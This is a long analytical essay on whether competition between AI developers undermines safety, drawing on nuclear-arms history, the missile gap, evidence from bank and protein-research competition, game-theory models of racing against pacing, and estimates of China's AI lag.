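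Gibbons still thinks the comparison is a useful warning about giving one person so much power. Members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's authority to launch first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. A company could likewise require several people to approve a release.

Safety engineering for AI also differs from safety engineering for nuclear weapons. Engineers designed every part of a bomb, so after the Goldsboro accident a reviewer could identify the switch that had prevented a nuclear explosion. Developers train an AI model instead of assembling it, and they often can't explain why it gave a dangerous answer.

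The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) makes a different argument against the Manhattan Project comparison in *Against historic normalization*. The project was a government programme. In his *Financial Times* column of 2 October, Tooze argues that AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, and that technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race intensified. He describes the result as "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering".

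Tooze acknowledges that profit also played a part in the Cold War, when contractors worked hard to keep Washington alarmed and spending. But President Roosevelt could have cancelled the Manhattan Project without causing a stock market crash. A government that stopped AI development today might well cause one. That risk makes restraint harder than the history of arms treaties suggests. It weakens the nuclear comparison more than the banking one, because borrowing heavily to keep up with rivals is a familiar problem for bank supervisors.

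### Learning from the differences

Critics usually reject the nuclear comparison because AI is different. But the central finding of Hatz's review is that scholars can learn from nuclear history without assuming that the two technologies are alike. If a policy succeeded with nuclear weapons but would fail with AI, it is useful to find out why.

The International Atomic Energy Agency measures a country's nuclear material, seals the containers and returns to check that nothing is missing. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium for a secret bomb, the container is a kilogram short. But a thief can steal an AI model by copying it, which leaves the original in place, so counting models would not reveal the theft.

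To adapt the method, a regulator has to find a part of AI development that is physical and hard to copy. Advanced chips are both, so several works in Hatz's review propose controlling chips instead of software.

One of them, by Girish Sastry and colleagues, then describes differences between chips and uranium. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden uranium. Once a developer releases a trained model, other people can use it without repeating the training, so controls on chips may come too late. A regulator would also have to protect the model's files from theft and decide whether to allow their release.

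Someone who knew nothing about nuclear inspections might also have thought of regulating chips, so the comparison deserves only part of the credit. Hatz also left out works that discussed the comparison without studying a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI. Most of the writers she reviewed therefore already thought that nuclear history had lessons for AI. Her review shows that careful scholars can use the comparison well, but it can't show how often it misleads politicians.

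Some critics also make nuclear history tidier than it was when they argue that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich answers in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where that line was. Iran's enrichment programme is an example, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Governments had to negotiate the line, and they would have to do the same for AI.

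LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons.

### The case for winning

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. Gibbons recalls that three months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

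People who want to win the race can admit that racing is dangerous if they think losing would be worse. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the point that advanced AI could greatly increase a state's power. If the United States slowed down and China did not, the lead would pass to an authoritarian government, perhaps for good. China might also agree to slow down and then break the pause, as the Soviet Union did with nuclear testing in 1961.

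The two-developer game can include this fear. In the original version, the loser of the race got nothing. Suppose instead that losing costs 100, because the rival uses its victory to dominate you:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 0, 0 | −75, 45 |
| **Hasty** | 45, −75 | −30, −30 |

Haste now beats care by 45 whatever the rival does, up from 15. A treaty that made both sides careful would still be worth 30 to each, but it would need much stronger enforcement. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty for cheating must now exceed 90 instead of 30. So people who greatly fear a Chinese victory have good reason to distrust weak agreements, but they still have just as much reason to want one that works.

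A second argument for racing is that a big lead gives a country time to be cautious. A country that is two years ahead can test for a year and still be first. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Racing now could therefore leave more time for safety work later, if the leader pauses to use it.

The history of the Manhattan Project makes this doubtful. Soviet spies infiltrated it, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes in one of the studies Hatz reviews that an AI project would leak secrets too, even if its security were as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work at the end. Ord therefore opposes putting that work off until powerful AI is nearly ready.

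A race can also continue after the reason for it has gone. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first. In late 1944 Allied investigators found documents showing that the German programme was years behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, but almost everyone else carried on. By then the project had a large budget and a new purpose in the war against Japan. An American crash programme for AI might be just as hard to stop if China turned out to be far behind.

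The AI Now Institute objects that treating AI as a race can make any limit on AI companies look unpatriotic. It also points out that supporting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country competitive. For example, France set up a national computer company in 1966, partly because the US government had blocked the sale of an American supercomputer to the French nuclear programme. The company never caught up with IBM, and within ten years the French government merged it into a partly American-owned competitor.

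*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's security centre, CISAC, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. That warning applies to the second version of the game, which assumes that one side wins everything and dominates the other. If the loser only has a slightly worse model, most of the extra reason to rush disappears.

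The case for keeping an existing lead is stronger than the case for a crash programme to extend it. A lead gives a country some room to be careful and to bargain, but a crash programme uses up that room and encourages its rival to hurry. Both cases also depend on how far behind China really is.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has a sound economic basis. Suppose that testing and audits cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but half for a company with $40 million. The large company might welcome such a rule even if it did nothing for safety. People outside the Trump administration share this suspicion. Tooze notes in his column that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for pacing, people immediately suspected them of spreading fear to protect a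 fragile monopoly.

American aviation shows the danger is real. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board and its predecessor decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. In 40 years they let no new company join the major airlines on the main routes. Congress then abolished these controls, new airlines entered, and fares fell.

But Congress kept the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for AI, kept certifying aircraft and airlines, and flying continued to get safer. Safety rules are expensive for newcomers, but they protect incumbents less than letting a regulator decide how many companies the market needs. An AI law could reduce the danger by setting published standards that any company can meet and giving the regulator no say over prices or the number of developers.

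The computing threshold in Amodei's plan should also exempt most of the small developers Sacks is worried about. It would have to rise over time, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold would gradually apply to smaller companies.

A company can profit from a rule that the public needs anyway. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, backed international limits in 1986 and stood to make money from selling substitutes. The treaty that followed in 1987 has still protected the ozone layer. Anthropic's interest in AI rules is a reason to check how they are written, but it isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary.

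### The races that nobody remembers

Arguments from history are also subject to selection bias, because disasters get inquiries, books and films, while races that end without harm are soon forgotten. Suppose there have been 100 technology races and ten ended in disaster. If historians write about all ten disasters but only five of the harmless races, two thirds of the races a reader learns about will have ended in disaster, although the true share is one in ten.

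Even the true share of races that ended in disaster wouldn't show that racing was to blame. If ten in every 100 races ended in disaster, and so did ten in every 100 unhurried projects, racing would have made no difference to the rate. Three of the four drug disasters described earlier owed little to competition.

One forgotten race was about AI. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. American and British officials feared that Japan would dominate computing, and each government responded with a large programme. The Japanese project ended without achieving its main aims, and nobody was hurt. A later race did a lot of good. In 1998 the company Celera set out to read the human genome before a publicly funded project could, and both had a draft by 2000, years earlier than the public project had planned.

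Supporters of racing select their examples too. They remember the Manhattan Project because it worked, and seldom mention the French computer company.

Other kinds of selection make the past look safer than it was. Governments hid some of the worst accidents, including the explosion at Mayak. Nobody would be left to write the history of a race that killed everyone, so the record can never include the worst outcome. Tooze adds that people tend to choose comparisons with a comforting end, and that they talk about the nuclear arms race partly because the world survived it.

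There was also only one Cold War, and nobody can rerun it without the treaties. Hatz discusses both problems only briefly. They are less serious for claims about how a particular rule works. Thousands of banks have operated under capital requirements, so researchers can see how banks get around them without knowing how often races end badly. The problems are more serious for the claim that rivalry makes people careless, because testing it requires comparing similar companies that faced more and less competition, including the ones where nothing went wrong.

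## Does competition itself make developers less careful?

To test whether competition causes carelessness or merely coincides with it, economists look for natural experiments, which are changes in law or circumstance that the people studied did not choose. Frontier AI developers are too few for such a study, and they all face much the same rivals, so the evidence comes from banks, rating agencies and laboratories. Most of it suggests that competition makes people less careful, but the size of the effect varies widely and some findings are disputed.

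### Banks and rating agencies

For most of the 20th century, American states kept out banks from other states. They began to admit them in 1982, each at its own pace and with its own choice of partner states, until a federal law ended the remaining barriers in 1995. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) combines these changes with banks' tendency to expand near their headquarters. When California admitted banks from Arizona in 1987, for example, banks in southern California could expect more new competition than banks in the north of the state. The paper compares banks in the same state and year, so a local recession or a new state policy can't explain the differences between them.

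The study measured risk at 446 banking groups from 1987 to 1995, mainly by how much their share prices moved from day to day. Raising the competition a bank faced from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the sample made its share price about 48% more volatile. Competition also reduced banks' profits and the value of their licences, as Keeley's theory predicts. Banks responded by lending to more new customers and earning more of their income outside lending.

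However, a bank's share price can be volatile even if the bank lends as carefully as before, because investors may worry that a rival might take its customers. Jiang and colleagues used share prices partly because banks sometimes manipulate their accounts. They found an effect when they measured competition bank by bank, but not when they used cruder measures that gave every bank in a state the same score. They think the cruder measures are misleading, because a troubled economy could change both a state's banking laws and the health of its banks. But an earlier study of the same reforms used a statewide measure and found that banks ended up with fewer bad loans.

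In theory, competition between banks can also lead to fewer bad loans. The economists John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò pointed out in 2005 that borrowers choose risks too, and that competition makes loans cheaper. Suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between a safe project that returns 115 and a gamble that returns 125 or 60 with equal chance. If the bank charges 10% interest, the owner keeps 5 from the safe project but expects 7.5 from the gamble, and so gambles. If competition cuts the interest rate to 2%, the owner keeps 13 from the safe project and expects only 11.5 from the gamble, and so chooses the safe project, which makes the bank's loan safer.

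In the earlier example of a bank that gambles, competition had the opposite effect because the bank's owners made the choice. Both effects can occur at once, which may be why studies of banks disagree. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) studied American bank deregulation from 1986 to 2014 and found that more competition led banks to aim for more capital, which would make them safer. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2016), in *Competition and Bank Opacity*, found that competition also led banks to report their finances more honestly, with fewer signs of manipulation and fewer corrections to published figures.

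Boyd and De Nicolò's argument is hard to apply to AI, because customers have no new reason to use a model safely when it becomes cheaper. The finding about honest accounts may apply better, because it is harder for a developer to exaggerate how good its model is when customers can easily try several others.

Credit rating agencies offer a second test. They judge how likely companies are to repay their bonds, and the companies they rate pay their fees. Those companies prefer high ratings, so an agency has a reason to be generous. It stays honest largely to protect its reputation and the income that depends on it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but between 1997 and 2007 a smaller agency, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry from less than a tenth to about a third.

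Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how the two older agencies reacted. As Fitch's share of an industry rose, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and Standard & Poor's became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one calculation, companies that Standard & Poor's rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated higher when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

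This evidence is weaker because Fitch chose where to expand, and it might have done best in industries where defaults were hard for anyone to predict. Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch did best. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The claim that competition inflated ratings is therefore in doubt. It also applies better to AI's outside testers than to its developers, because rating agencies judge other companies' risks.

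### Hurry and mistakes

Rivalry could also make people careless by leaving them less time. The FDA has no rival, but it does work under deadlines. Since 1992 drug makers have paid the agency fees, and in return it has promised to decide most applications by a set date. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to turn out to be dangerous.

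The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The study covered drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved close to a deadline, 15% later left the market or received the FDA's most serious warning, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

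These percentages amount to about 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 approved at other times, so reclassifying a few drugs could noticeably change the result. Reviewers may also need until the deadline to decide difficult applications, and those drugs might have caused problems however long the review lasted. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, confirmed that decisions pile up before deadlines and again linked these late decisions to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer but also knew its own records well.

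If the link is real, hurry leads to mistakes. The best evidence on the separate question of whether rivalry leads to hurry comes from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Scientists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so researchers can measure the quality of the work without relying on anyone's opinion.

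Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how often other researchers would cite its structure. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much structures typically differ in quality).

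Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups tasked with mapping as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to race. They spent more time on promising proteins than on others, while the other laboratories spent less. The quality of their structures also fell as the proteins became more promising, but less steeply. If competition explains only the difference between the two kinds of laboratory, it shortened work on promising proteins by more than four months and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a cautious estimate, because the public groups may have felt some competition too.

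They also ran a survey asking structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was very probably working on the same thing, and others that almost certainly nobody was. Scientists with a rival expected to submit their paper after 11 months, and those without one after 17. The survey also asked which of six precautions they would take, such as repeating the main experiment, and scientists with a rival scored 3.4% lower. Only 309 of about 3,000 people replied, and some may have described how they ought to behave rather than how they would. A wider survey of more than 8,000 researchers, which included other fields, produced similar results in nearly every field.

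The scientists expected to save a third of their time while skipping very few precautions, yet the database suggests that hurried work is worse. One explanation is that people still do every check when they hurry, but do each one less well. If so, a list of the tests an AI developer has completed would not show how much care it took.

Later teams eventually made up about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, usually by redoing the experiments from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Racing therefore wasted money but did little lasting damage to biology. AI developers could correct many of their mistakes in the same way, but not those that had already caused a disaster.

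### How players copy each other

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people played a simple AI race. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end.

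Each unsafe choice also raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. For someone who always chose the unsafe option, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Someone who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers registered their main predictions before the experiment, so they could not later present a chance pattern as one they had expected. The predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict how they played either.

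Fernández Domingos and Han then searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players copied their opponents. When two players were level, an unsafe move by one raised the other's odds of choosing the unsafe option next by 80% to 90%. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

The study's title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence that this makes players less careful is weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to the unsafe one, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely. Among players who had themselves just chosen the unsafe option, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again.

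These patterns need to be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on them, because the researchers found them by searching the data. Every player had a rival, so the study can't show whether people would have been more careful alone. But it does suggest how a race to the bottom could spread. If companies copy each other as these players did, the first one to cut its safety tests does harm beyond its own model by leading others to cut theirs.

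### When companies would slow down without being forced

In the experiment, an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it. Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two companies in which one company's haste can cause a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while safety research keeps up with the more capable company. Once that company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

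If the companies start level with safety research, they can pace by both advancing at speed g, which involves no risk, or they can race at full speed. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate a, and its rival's progress reduces them at a smaller rate b. So each company's profits grow at a rate of a − b if both race, and at g(a − b) if both pace. By pacing, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(a − b).

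In return they avoid the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that risk as the effective hazard, h, which is the constant rate of disaster that would cost a racing company as much as the changing risk it actually faces. Joint pacing is worth at least as much to the companies as joint racing when

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

In other words, the risk they avoid must be at least as large as the growth they give up.

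For example, suppose a is 2, b is 1, g is one half and h is 0.9. By pacing, the companies give up growth of 0.5 to avoid a hazard of 0.9, so pacing is better. How much better depends on r, the rate at which they discount future profits. If r is 3, pacing is worth 1 / (r − g(a − b)), or 0.40, for each unit of a company's current rate of profit, and racing is worth 1 / (r − (a − b) + h), or about 0.34. Each company would be about 16% better off if both paced.

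They might still race. A company that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)a, because its rival continues to improve and take its profits. In the example that is 1, which is more than the hazard of 0.9. A company that expects its rival to race whatever happens will therefore race too. The hazard falls into one of three ranges:

| Effective hazard in the example | What the companies do |
|---|---|
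| Below 0.5 | Race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pace |

The middle range gives more reason for hope than the two-developer game, in which haste was better whatever the rival did. Here a company wants to pace if its rival will do the same, so a credible promise could be enough to move both from racing to pacing. Secrecy makes this harder, because a company that can hide new models for a while before releasing them can build a lead before its rival reacts. Even a high hazard doesn't guarantee pacing if safety research has already fallen far behind, because the companies would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

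A rough calculation suggests that real AI companies may be in the lowest range. The 16.6% five-year chance of catastrophe that Saeri and colleagues reported for competitive dynamics is about 3.6% a year if the risk is steady. Companies that cared only about profit would then pace only if racing raised their annual profit growth by no more than about 3.6 percentage points. Investors in frontier developers hope for much more than that. A catastrophe that killed a million people also might not end the companies' profits, which would give them even less reason to slow down.

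The calculation leaves out any concern the companies have for the public. Fudenberg and Koh say such concern would make pacing easier. Their model also assumes that both companies agree about the risk. In reality a company that thinks the danger is small will want to race, and its rivals will have to decide whether to follow. Better evidence about the danger could therefore slow a race even if no law changed.

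### AI developers that cited their rivals

Several AI companies have loosened their safety practices since the start of 2025, and they or people close to them have blamed competition. These explanations are weaker evidence than the studies of banks and biologists, because nobody can observe how the same company would have acted without rivals. Companies also have an incentive to blame competitors, since that makes them look better than admitting that safety tests are expensive.

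In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The competition they described was between countries more than between companies.

That April, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangers. Testers had months for earlier models, including six for GPT-4, released in 2023. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may well be true, since automated tests can do far more in a day than people can. But some dangers take time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous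 abilities were found only after two months.

A few days later OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy, under which it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This has some logic, because one company's caution protects fewer people once a rival has released something equally dangerous. But it also resembles how players in the experiment became less careful after their opponents did. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

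Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It replaced this with promises to publish more about the risks of its models and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that making commitments alone did not make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic said it would still delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model also slows down while its rival catches up. Anthropic delayed its next model later that year, which shows that a developer can hold back while competing, but it had already given up the promise that would have required it to.

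## Are the rivals as close as the racers believe?

A developer that shortens its safety tests because of a rival is acting on a belief about how close the rival is and what it intends. Twice in 20 years, the United States rushed to build a weapon because capable people believed an enemy was about to get it first, but both times the enemy was far behind.

### The German bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin. The news alarmed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler took power. He had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to keep the idea secret. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and by the summer of 1939 it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Szilard helped draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt a bomb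 might be possible and asked the government to support research. Roosevelt approved a full programme in October 1941.

Germany decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Werner Heisenberg and other physicists and came away believing that a bomb would take at least three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of materials and workers. It kept a small reactor project, which never achieved a chain reaction. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942.

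British intelligence concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large nuclear weapons programme. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted stronger evidence, and his staff prepared radiation detectors for the Normandy landings in case the Germans spread radioactive poison. That evidence came in November, when an Allied team found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

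Joseph Rotblat left soon afterwards, but officials made him keep his reasons to himself, so his example could not spread. The reasons he recalled in 1985 for his colleagues staying did not depend on Germany. Most often, they had wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped to save lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on the same kind of rocket. An expert panel then secretly warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, later described secret estimates from 1958 that predicted several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961. Khrushchev encouraged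 the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

American spy satellites began returning photographs that August. By September 1961 analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. According to Ellsberg, they had found only four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about 40. Khrushchev had been bluffing. His first long-range missile was clumsy and slow to fuel, and he had chosen to wait for better ones.

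By then the United States had put 60 medium-range missiles in Britain and was installing 45 more in Italy and Turkey, to cover the supposed gap until its long-range missiles were ready. The missiles in Turkey became part of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. The United States kept building even after it learned the truth, and had 1,054 long-range missiles on land by 1967. The Soviet Union, which now really was behind, had caught up by about 1970.

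Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, argues from these two cases that each rush mainly brought a dangerous weapon forward, the bomb by perhaps a decade and the missiles by about five years. He fears that well-meaning people who worry about AI will decide that a rival has a real chance of getting there first, and will call for a crash programme against an opponent who isn't racing. He wants them to look for evidence first, such as where the computing power is, what governments are spending, and whether leading researchers have stopped publishing. He also distrusts secrecy, which kept both mistakes from scrutiny, and he reminds scientists that neither programme could have gone ahead without them.

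Belfield's dates are guesses. British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so someone might have built one soon after the war anyway. He also grants that the physicists of 1939 were arguably right to start, given what they knew.

In the two-developer game, a developer with no rival is sure of the prize, so haste only adds an expected accident loss of 15. With a rival, haste gains 15. A developer should therefore rush only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to be real. But suppose losing the race means a loss of 1,000 because the winner would be Hitler. Haste then gains 315 if the rival is real, so a chance of about 5% that it is real is enough to justify rushing. By December 1944 the chance that Germany was a real rival was close to zero, and the race with Germany no longer justified haste.

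### Rivals who were closer than they looked

Underestimating a rival can be just as wrong. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. Groves had said it could take up to 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris a few days later. Klaus Fuchs and other spies had supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Soviet scientists copied. Historians often credit espionage with saving them a year or two. Several American physicists who didn't know about the spies had predicted about five years, which was much closer than the official estimates.

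The Soviet Union and the West made opposite mistakes about each other's biological weapons programmes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly ran the largest programme in history, partly because its leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Western governments, meanwhile, long underestimated the Soviet programme.

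A surprise like that of 1949 may already have happened in AI. In 2026, Chinese and Japanese developers gained on the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies had expected, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### Does it help to see the rival?

Drug makers and banks know far more about their competitors than Groves knew about Heisenberg. Since 2007 American law has required companies to list most drug trials after Phase 1 in a public register, which shows what each company is testing, on how many patients, and when it expects to finish. Large banks publish their accounts every quarter.

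In medicine, seeing what rivals are doing can calm a race because it reveals failures. The economist Joshua Krieger found that companies became more than twice as likely to abandon a drug after a competitor gave up on one that targeted the same disease and worked in the same way. In the mortgage boom, seeing rivals intensified the race. Countrywide could see its competitors' terms and match them, and UBS could see from other banks' results how far behind it was, but neither could easily see how bad the loans were.

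AI resembles the mortgage boom more than the drug register, because developers see their rivals' successes but little of their caution. Public rankings show within days whose model is ahead, but nobody publishes a comparable ranking of how much care went into each model, and developers rarely announce that an expensive training run has failed.

### How far behind is China?

The gap, measured in months, has been fairly steady. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

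Then on 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at one kind of programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described an AI race reset overnight. But Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose to publish, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed it well behind at hacking. The table shows these results alongside the programming scores Counterpoint Research reported.

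| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages and apps (Arena score) | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Simulated attack on a company network (average steps completed, out of 32) | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws turned into full control of the target (out of 41) | 0 | 20 |

The hacking tests were preliminary and covered few tasks, but they measured a capability closer to what worries governments. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

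Percentages make the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a shortfall of 6% in June, down from 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These figures are hard to interpret because scores bunch together as a test gets too easy. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another scores 94, they are about 3% apart, but the second makes twice as many mistakes.

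Epoch AI calculates that downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. The Decoder reports that the British institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A lead of four to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate, and the lead has probably shrunk. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

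Whether the lead keeps shrinking depends partly on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In one Chinese project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called distillation one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

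A developer that learns mainly from its rival's models can follow closely but will struggle to overtake, and it will slow down if the leader does. Soviet physicists got similar help from spies, but they went on to develop their own designs.

Events in November gave the US official some support. A person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that the Chinese company Z.AI had not released its next flagship model on time, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. On 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power altogether. But on 23 November Z.AI released a smaller model that, it says, performs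 as well as models about three or four times its size. If that is right, engineering can make up for some of the missing chips.

None of this shows what China is trying to do, and the missile gap estimates were most wrong about Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union could have built hundreds of missiles by 1961 and chose not to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that it is hard to call the contest a race, because the two countries want different things from AI. Beijing's support for distillation fits that view, since its stated purpose is to make AI cheap enough for factories. But Moonshot and DeepSeek are plainly trying to build the most capable models they can, and a government can change its aims, as the Soviet Union did after 1961.

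### Who gains from a small gap?

Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to look strong, and the US Air Force had its own reasons to believe him. Many people now gain from saying that China is close. The claim helps Chinese developers attract customers and helps American officials justify tighter controls on chips. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", but he argues that Nvidia should therefore be free to sell there. President Trump has said that the United States leads "by a lot", in a clip that opens a Brookings podcast. Amodei may be right that the American lead is large enough to give some of it up for safety work but fragile enough to need protecting, but this description is also convenient for him because his plan depends on it.

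The threat of a close rival is most useful to people who oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban argued that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

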